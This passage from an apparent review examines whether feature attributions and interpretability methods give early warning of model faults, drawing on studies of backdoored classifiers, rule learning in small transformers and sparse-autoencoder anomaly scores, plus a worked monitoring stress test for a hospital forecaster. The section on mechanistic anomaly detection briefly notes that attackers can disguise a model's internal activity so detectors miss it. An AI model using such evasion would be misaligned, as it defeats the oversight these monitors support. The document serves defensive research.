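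Adebayo and colleagues take the third row to mean that the maps give no warning when the inspector sees only untagged images. This is unsurprising, because an attribution map can't highlight a tag that isn't there. However, the similarity in that row is weak on the paper's own scale, so it isn't enough to conclude that the flawed model's maps looked normal. We would also need to know how similar the maps of two normal models are.

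They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants who saw only the flawed model's predictions gave it a median rating of 4. Among participants who had not been warned about possible cues, each of the three types of explanation lowered the median to 3, which was still not a rejection of the model.

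When participants knew about the possible cues, the median was still 3 with SmoothGrad. It fell to 2 only with TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept chosen in advance, such as stripes, affects the prediction of a class.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations from models with and without the cue. A developer with only one, possibly flawed, model has no normal model to compare it with.

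### Twenty-four altered models

In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) measured how much maps vary between normal models. They used twelve copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random starting point. They also collected 24 altered versions and computed maps for 50 ordinary images. Each model's anomaly score was the average distance between its maps and those of the normal models, divided by the average distance among the normal models. A method detected an altered model if that model's score exceeded the scores of all twelve normal models. An unaltered model would do this by chance about one time in thirteen.

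Ten of the altered models were trained in unusual ways, such as with heavy noise, which usually lowered their ordinary accuracy too. The other 14 had subtler faults. Six had a *backdoor*, a hidden pattern that makes the model fail on any image that contains it. Four were trained on images with the class number printed in a corner, three saw no images of one class during training, and one was trained on pictures with blurred faces. The table shows how many models each method detected.

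| Method | Unusual training (10) | Backdoor (6) | Printed number (4) | Missing class (3) | Blurred faces (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM highlights broad regions of an image, and guided Grad-CAM combines it with guided backpropagation. Caricatures, the only method here that doesn't produce attributions, generates an exaggerated picture of what a layer responds to.

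The methods were most reliable for the models that an ordinary accuracy test would usually have caught. Denain and Steinhardt also made the task easy, because real models differ in much more than their random starting point, and half of the backdoors affected 30% to 50% of the training images. They therefore treat failure as strong evidence against a method but success as only weak evidence for it.

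The models trained without one class are the closest parallel to a model facing an extreme event absent from its training data. They misclassified every image of the missing class, yet no method detected that any of these models was faulty. With a different measure of distance between maps, two methods detected one of the three. Testing the models on a few images of the missing class would have revealed the fault.

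In a second test, the researchers mixed 40 ordinary images with 40 on which an altered model behaved abnormally, and checked whether the anomaly score was higher for the second group. For backdoors, the four attribution methods separated the two groups well, with AUCs of 0.94 or higher. These methods included integrated gradients, which had detected only one of the six models from ordinary images. As with the hospital tag, the maps were informative once the inspector had an image containing the cue. For two of the three missing classes, however, the attribution methods' AUCs were between 0.40 and 0.61, close to chance.

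### Recognising unfamiliar images by their gradients

Attributions can also be used to flag individual images that differ from the training data. *GAIA* (2023) computes a network's score for each possible label and then works backwards through the network. This shows how steeply each score changes with every value in the internal feature maps, the grids of numbers that one layer passes to the next:

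$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^{kl}_{ij}}$$

Here *S_c* is the score for label *c*, and *A* is the value at position (*i*, *j*) of one feature map. The method converts these gradients into measures of abnormality and combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. It does not require the image's true label.

The two versions of the method, GAIA-Z and GAIA-A, measure abnormality differently. GAIA-Z had average AUCs of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90 in four groups of tests. GAIA-A did worse in the first three groups but better in the fourth, where it averaged 0.93. In GAIA-Z's worst single test, its AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.90 for GAIA-A. As with NDCG, the result depends heavily on how the method summarises the attributions.

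*At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) describes several simpler detectors, which use numbers that the network already produces when it makes a prediction. The simplest uses the probability of the most likely label, which tends to be lower for unfamiliar images. Another combines the network's scores for the labels in an "energy" function, and a third measures how far the image's internal representation is from those typical of each class. *GAIA* also requires the backward calculation, so it has to beat these detectors on the same images to justify the extra computation.

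Results from related tasks give some reason for caution. In the driving simulator, an ensemble gave better warnings than attention maps. Denain and Steinhardt also cite a later benchmark in which most attribution methods could roughly locate a backdoor's trigger but did not beat a simple baseline.

### Predicting which rule a model has learned

The tests described so far involve few models. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. They tried to use familiar data to predict how each would behave on unfamiliar data. Transformers contain *attention heads*, which control how much information each position in a text receives from earlier positions. The attention weights show where information comes from, but they are not attributions.

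The models had to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules gave the same answer for every string in training. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires correct nesting. The rules give different answers for `())(`, because the numbers are equal but the third bracket has no earlier opening bracket to match.

All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On 1,000 strings like `())(`, judged by the nesting rule, 66 models scored exactly 0% and 28 scored at least 90%, a difference that ordinary test scores did not reveal.

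Li and colleagues looked for heads whose weights, at the end of a string, separate the brackets that break the nesting rule from those that don't. In `())(`, a hypothetical head with weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.15 would do so, because the third bracket has the highest weight. They called a head *hierarchical* if it separated the brackets, in either direction, on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both types.

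Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. The check found 68% of all the models that did so. Li and colleagues then predicted the behaviour of models they had held out, and measured the predictions by AUC:

| Information used | Random held-out models | Models from an unseen training setup |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
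| Five statistics of the attention weights | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Number of layers, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the researchers had already seen models with the same depth and weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training), these basic facts predicted behaviour better than attention patterns did. For a new combination of depth and weight decay, the basic facts were almost useless, but the attention patterns still helped. This is good evidence that inspecting a model can reveal a weakness before a test on new data does, although only in very small models with up to 153,000 parameters.

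The result was weaker for 79 larger models, each with about 19 million parameters, that turned English statements into questions. The relevant attention pattern was present in 59 of them, and about 76% of those 59 followed the grammatical rule on unfamiliar sentences. The reported figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models did so. Finding the pattern therefore raised the chance that a model would follow the rule by only nine percentage points. Not finding it was more informative, because only about 40% of the models without it followed the rule.

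A pattern that predicts a rule doesn't necessarily help the model apply it. When Li and colleagues replaced the bracket models' attention weights with uniform ones, models with one type of hierarchical head got worse at applying the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings, but models with another type improved. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average, so testing on those alone would have shown little about how much the heads mattered on unfamiliar ones. In the question models, removing the relevant heads changed almost nothing.

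Similarly, *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) found models trained on sequences of brackets whose attention patterns were easy to read but misleading, because information can bypass the attention heads. An attention pattern can still help reveal a problem in a model, even though changing the pattern may not fix the problem.

The researchers also knew both possible rules beforehand. Anyone who knows them can test which one the model follows by giving it the string `())(`. Inspecting attention would be more useful when nobody can construct such a test or determine the right answer, but in those cases it is also harder to know which pattern to look for.

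### Comparing circuits across variants of a task

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied larger models. A *circuit* is the part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. Sun gives every connection *e* between components a score for its importance:

$$c(e)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(M_{\{e\}}(x),y)-L(M(x),y)\bigr]$$

*M* is the model, *M*₍ₑ₎ is the same model with the connection disrupted, and *L* measures performance against the true answer *y*. The score is the average change in performance. Sun ranks all the connections by their scores for two variants of a task and computes the Spearman correlation between the rankings. A high correlation means the model relies on largely the same connections for both variants.

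In one experiment, Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, added two numbers of one to eight digits each. The 64 variants, one for each pair of lengths, fell into roughly five groups at a correlation cut-off of 0.6. Problems with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number, although the order does not affect the sum. Swapping the lengths could change accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

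The number of groups depends on the cut-off. All the variants form one group at 0.4, and each forms its own when the cut-off is close to 1. Sun also checked the groups with a visualisation that does not use the cut-off, and they remained distinct.

In another experiment, phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, evaluated logical expressions. Adding brackets to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value never changes the answer, but the model used significantly different circuits when brackets were added, and its performance fell by 40%. If the expression also contains "and", brackets can change the answer, so a good model should process it differently. The model used different circuits in this case too, and its performance was more stable. To judge whether a change in circuits is good or bad, an analyst therefore has to know whether the variants should be solved in the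 same way.

Like loss attributions, Sun's measure requires knowing the correct answers, so it is better suited to diagnosis than to early warning. The low accuracy shows that the model fails when the second number is longer, and the circuits suggest that it hasn't learned that the order of the numbers doesn't matter.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, avoid the need for new labels. They start with a task for which researchers have already identified at least part of the model's internal mechanism. For example, a model has to determine whether an item's price lies between two limits. Internally, it represents whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one.

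The new prompts might use a lira sign instead of a dollar sign. Huang and colleagues copy the two internal values from a new prompt into the model while it processes familiar prompts. If the output then consistently matches the model's answer to the new prompt, the model probably used its normal mechanism, so Huang and colleagues predict that the answer is correct. The check needs correct answers for some familiar prompts, but none for the new ones.

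Across five tasks, this method improved the average AUC for predicting correct answers by 13.84% over earlier methods, which included the model's confidence and classifiers trained on other internal features. On familiar data, methods based on the causal features were only about as good as confidence or slightly better, so their advantage appeared mainly under shift. However, someone must first work out the mechanism, and the tests did not cover concept shift because they used only changes that left the correct procedure the same.

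### Detecting unusual internal activity

The mechanisms behind most behaviours of large models are unknown. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* is meant to catch cases where a model reaches an answer in an unusual way, without identifying the mechanism. The detector learns the model's usual internal activity from trusted data and flags new cases where that activity differs.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors using many internal features and scoring rules on models with known quirks. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They think the technique may be useful where little is at stake, but is not ready for uses where mistakes would be serious. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) notes that attackers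 can also disguise a model's internal activity so that detectors of this kind miss it.

Suresh and colleagues measure unusual activity with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the dictionary has 65,536 features. The energy score of an input combines two signs of unfamiliarity:

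$$F(x)=\frac{\|x-Dz\|^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing the internal state *x*, divided by the typical error *s* on training data. In the second term, *zᵢ* is the strength of feature *i* and *pᵢ* is the fraction of training examples in which it was active. A feature active in half of the training examples adds nothing, while one active in 1% of them adds 4.6 for each unit of strength. The score rises when the dictionary describes the input badly or uses rare features to describe it.

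To control what was unfamiliar to the model, the researchers trained a small one on children's stories without spelling mistakes. When every word had a mistake, the number of active features rose by nearly 30%. They then put spelling mistakes into questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Llama's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% with mistakes in 5% of the words. The number of active features rose as the mistakes increased.

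These averages show that both quantities respond to spelling mistakes, but not that the questions with the most active features are the ones the model gets wrong. A spelling checker would also flag the misspelled questions, without access to the model. The count for Llama may also partly reflect input length, because a misspelled word often splits into more tokens. Suresh and colleagues ruled this out in the small model by feeding it text one character at a time.

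The direction of the change also differs between studies. Jin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, found that harder or less familiar inputs activate fewer dimensions of a language model's internal state, most clearly in the final layers. This is compatible with the finding of Suresh and colleagues, who counted dictionary features in layer 19 of Llama's 32 layers and used a different kind of shift. A monitor that raises an alarm only when activity spreads could miss a shift that concentrates it. An analyst would have to set the threshold separately for each layer and each measure.

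Monitors of this kind also require access to the model's internals. Suresh and colleagues found that a 5% rate of spelling mistakes lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o mini from 82.1% to 74.9% and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.3% to 86.5%. They could measure only the loss of accuracy, because OpenAI does not give outsiders access to either model's internal activity.

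## Monitoring in use and how to run a stress test

Commercial attribution monitors are much simpler than the methods researchers have tried on image and language models. They work on tabular data. At regular intervals, they average the attributions of recent cases and compare the result with a baseline, usually the training data.

### What the commercial tools compute

The settings in this table come from *Feature attribution drift for models in production* by Amazon Web Services (AWS), *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* and *Introduction to Model Monitoring* by Google Cloud, and *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* by Microsoft.

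| Tool | What it compares | How often | Default alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor | The ranking of features, by NDCG | Hourly batches | Below 0.9 |
| Google Vertex AI, version 1 | The average size of each feature's attribution | Every 24 hours, or as often as hourly | 0.3 for input drift, none given for attributions |
| Google, version 2 (preview) | Each feature's SHAP values | The user decides | None |
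| Microsoft Azure (preview) | The ranking of features, by NDCG | The user decides | The user decides |

AWS illustrates its score with a college admissions model. In the training data, the attributions are 0.70 for the SAT score, 0.50 for school grades and 0.05 for class rank. In the live data, they are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, which reverses the ranking and gives an NDCG of 0.69. If class rank had stayed at 0.05, only the top two features would have changed places, and NDCG would be 0.93. The SAT score could therefore lose six sevenths of its attribution without triggering an alert. An alert also doesn't identify which feature changed, because the service computes one score for the whole ranking, as AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* explains.

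Google's measure has a different weakness. Taly and Sato of Google point out in a 2021 blog post, *Monitoring feature attributions*, that a change in average attribution has the same units as the prediction. No single default threshold could therefore suit both a model that predicts the probability of admission and one that forecasts daily arrivals. A threshold of 0.3 would mean 30 percentage points for the first but less than a third of a patient for the second.

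In version 2, Google Cloud sets no attribution threshold unless the customer supplies one. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Run monitoring jobs* uses 0.0003. It also contains a schedule labelled daily whose setting, `0 * * * *`, runs the job every hour. A customer who copied it would run 24 times as many checks as intended.

Amazon closed its tool to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features, although existing customers can keep using it. The migration guide, *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*, lists attribution drift among the things the replacement covers but doesn't explain how to monitor it. AWS's *Clarify availability change* advises customers to compute SHAP values themselves on a schedule but also gives no threshold.

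The replacement's ready-made alerts use inputs and labels instead. One version raises an alert when more than 30% of the features have drifted, and another when more than 5% have. With fewer than 20 features, a single drifting feature triggers the second.

### What operators have published

Microsoft recommends combining input drift and attribution drift "to get early warnings about model performance issues", but gives no evidence that the warnings come early. Nigenda and colleagues at Amazon cite the Google blog post to support their claim about early signals. Their own tests cover retraining, computing overhead and bias alerts, but not attribution alerts.

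The blog post describes an incident in October 2019, when a Google engineer received an alert that a feature had lost importance in a model that recommends content to billions of users. The model's accuracy had also dropped sharply. Another team's infrastructure migration had left the feature missing for many cases. The engineer retrained the model, two other features took over, and the model recovered.

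The alert was useful, but Taly and Sato don't say when accuracy began to fall, so the lead time is unknown. They also don't say how many alerts uncovered no problem. A simple count of missing values would probably have revealed the same fault.

Meta's *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues, 2024) is the most informative published account of monitoring in use. It describes models that predict whether people will respond to personalised advertisements. The main alarm compares the number of responses the model predicted with the number that occurred. The team uses attributions only after this comparison, which requires labels, shows too large a difference. It then ranks the features by how far their attributions have changed, and an expert investigates those at the top.

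The team tested the ranking on eleven cases of corrupted features, one of them based on a real incident. In ten of these cases, they also tried a simpler method based on each feature's correlation with the prediction. Across those ten, attributions put 13 of the 20 corrupted features in the top 30, compared with 7 for the simpler method. This is good evidence that attributions help diagnose which features are corrupted, but it gives no false-alarm rate, because a top-30 list always contains 30 features, even when nothing is wrong.

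Vishnampet and colleagues also tried raising alerts directly from changes in attributions. These alerts had low precision because the team found it hard to distinguish corrupted features from label shift and concept shift. The team did not report a precision figure, and some of the unwanted alerts may have reflected real changes other than corrupted features. They still found it useful to calculate attributions continuously, because having them ready made diagnosis faster.

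The case based on a real incident also shows a risk in Google's advice to track the most important features. An encoding fault raised one feature's importance score from 0.003 to 0.63. Anyone who monitored only the features that were important before the fault would have missed it.

Practitioners still make the stronger claim. In *Right Predictions, Wrong Reasons*, a talk at a London conference in June 2026, Basu proposed tracking SHAP distributions to catch problems earlier. The published summary describes a practice and contains no data.

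None of these accounts reports how many attribution alarms there were, what share were false, or how much lead time they gave. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the wider field, lists choosing thresholds and linking detected shifts to actual outcomes as open problems.

### Weighing false alarms against rare events

Suppose a hospital checks its attributions once a day and sets the alarm to go off on 1% of ordinary days. It should expect 365 × 0.01 = 3.65 false alarms a year. If a serious event occurs once every four years, even a monitor that never misses one will raise 14.6 false alarms for each real one, so only about 6% of its alarms will be real.

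| Checks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate | False alarms per year | False alarms per real event |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.52 | 2.1 |
| Daily | 3.65 | 14.6 |
| Daily, with a separate alarm for each of 20 features | 73 | 292 |
| Hourly | 87.6 | 350 |

Whether 14.6 false alarms per real event are too many depends on how the hospital responds to them. If an analyst spends half a day on each, they take up about seven working days per real event, which may be worthwhile for several days' warning of an epidemic. If the hospital cancels planned operations each time, 14.6 is far too many. The attributions are useful only for the additional warning they provide, so they have no benefit if a count of daily arrivals would have raised an alarm on the same day.

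With 20 features, the hospital could keep the total false-alarm rate at or below 1% by allowing each feature a rate of 0.05%. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested this adjustment on input monitors in simulated 30-day periods. The adjustment substantially reduced false alarms but often made the monitors worse at detecting real drift.

A daily monitor would need to cut its false alarm rate to 0.07% to average one false alarm every four years. The hospital would need many more than four years of ordinary days to estimate the alarm threshold for that rate directly. It could instead check weekly or wait for an alarm to last several days, but either would shorten the lead time.

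The review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) warns that some teams ignore or switch off their monitors after repeated alerts that nobody can act on.

### A stress test in eight steps

Vendors don't publish these rates, so a team has to measure them on its own model, preferably before using it. The admission model can serve as the example.

1. Define harm and a useful warning. The hospital might count the model as failing when its bed forecast is wrong by more than ten beds a day, and decide that staff need three days' notice. It should define extreme cases by something known beforehand, such as the number of arrivals.

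2. Fix the model, the explainer, the background data, the length of the window and the metric, so that only the data change.

3. Estimate normal variation. Compute the metric on unshifted batches of consecutive days to obtain a null distribution, and keep half of the batches for step 5. Comparing similar periods reduces the noise. For features with a strong daily rhythm, Meta's team got steadier results by comparing each hour with the same hour on the previous day than with the hour before.

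4. Build the test shifts in the table below. They include shifts that should trigger an alarm and shifts that shouldn't.

5. Set every monitor to the same overall false-alarm rate, then check that rate on the batches kept aside. It takes about 300 independent batches without a single alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Without matching, a monitor with a looser threshold will tend to raise its alarm earlier, whether or not it is the better monitor.

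6. Run the competing monitors on the same data. They should include input drift, prediction drift, an estimate of performance from the model's confidence, and accuracy on labelled extreme cases. In a replay, all the outcomes are already on file, so the team has to withhold each label until the day it would really have arrived.

7. For every run, record the time of the alarm, the harm onset, the lead time and any miss. Measure fidelity on both the reference data and the shifted data.

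8. Repeat the test with different start dates, speeds of change and random seeds. Then fix the alarm rule and try it once on a later period that played no part in choosing it.

The average lead can be misleading in step 7 because it leaves out the misses. Suppose a monitor warns of five failures ten days ahead and misses another five. Its average lead is ten days, even though it missed half of the failures. The hospital learns more from the share of failures with at least three days' notice, which is 50% here.

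| Test | Example for the admission model | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Graded shift | Delete the means of arrival for 5%, 10%, 20% and then 50% of patients | An alarm before the model fails |
| Extreme cases | Train the model without the busiest winter, then test it on that winter | An alarm only if the model fails |
| Harmless shift | Change the mix of patients in a way the model handles well | No alarm |
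| Harmful shift with the same inputs | Relabel some admitted ambulance patients as sent home | An alarm from the monitors that use labels |

**Graded shifts.** The team should start with the feature that has the largest share of attribution, since a model with high SHAP concentration may have little else to rely on. In some runs, the damage should stop at 10%. If the damage always continues until the model fails, every early alarm will look like a correct prediction.

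Real extreme cases are the most valuable and the hardest to find. A team can get test cases with known outcomes by withholding them from training, as the researchers did with strong cyclones. It can then train one model with those cases and another without them, run both on the same winter, and check whether the monitor distinguishes the two models. Simulated cases are a reasonable substitute if a trusted simulator, such as a physics-based flood model, can supply the outcomes.

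Taly and Sato give a small example of a harmless shift and a hidden one. The outcome is 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1. In training, the second feature is always 0, so the model copies the first.

- Suppose every new case has a first feature of 1 and a second feature of 0. With a baseline of zero, the average attribution to the first feature doubles from 0.5 to 1, but every prediction is right.
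- Suppose instead that the second feature is 1 in every new case and the first is still evenly split. The attributions are exactly as before, but every prediction is wrong.

An input monitor would catch the second change. To create a failure that no label-free monitor can detect, the team has to alter the outcomes and leave the inputs alone, as in the last row of the table. Attribution alarms should then occur at the normal rate of 1%, because the inputs are the same as in ordinary batches. If they occur more often, the set-up contains a mistake.

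The choice of harmless shift can also bias the comparison, so a fair test includes changes both to features that the model ignores and to features that it uses correctly. Changing an ignored feature triggers input monitors and makes attributions look good, while changing a correctly used one makes attributions look bad.

### What to do after an alarm

Some teams will run several monitors together. The framework of Zafar and colleagues requires an audit if any one signal crosses its threshold. Four daily signals, each with a 1% false alarm rate, could produce up to 14.6 false alarms a year, so the first response has to take little effort.

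The team should check the data first, because Google Cloud's list of common causes includes changes in data sources, logging and upstream models, and an engineer can look for missing values or altered units in minutes. If the data are sound, the team should next obtain labels for a sample of recent cases, starting with the extreme ones, and rerun the model with different values of the suspect feature. If a mistake could do serious harm, staff can meanwhile keep extra beds open or decide the affected cases without the model.

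Retraining should come after the faulty feature is repaired. Retraining worked for Google because two other features could replace the missing one, but at Meta, a fault can contaminate the training data. If a corrupted feature makes the model overestimate interest in an advertisement, the system shows the advertisement to more people, and their lack of response becomes training data. Retraining on that data could make the problem worse.

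*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) tests a rule that uses input drift and labelled performance to choose between taking no action, correcting the predicted probabilities and retraining. The test used nine years of consumer credit records.

The rule reduced retraining costs by about 73% compared with retraining every year, and the model's AUC was only modestly lower. Rahman and Tabassum chose the rule's settings after seeing the results for all nine years, so a lender who had to choose them in advance would probably save less.

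Their rule also fails to act when input drift is low, even if the labels show that the model has got worse. If the hospital opened its day unit, the rule would leave the failing model in place. Measured failure should trigger a response whether or not the inputs or attributions have changed.

For the same reason, a week without an alarm doesn't prove that the model is working. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model is failing in any given week, and in the stress test the monitor detected 60% of failures, with a 1% false-alarm rate. After a week without an alarm, the chance of failure is still about 0.8%. For a pure concept shift, the monitor raises an alarm no more often than on ordinary data, so the chance remains 2%. The hospital therefore has to keep comparing its bed forecast with actual admissions, even when the attributions look steady.
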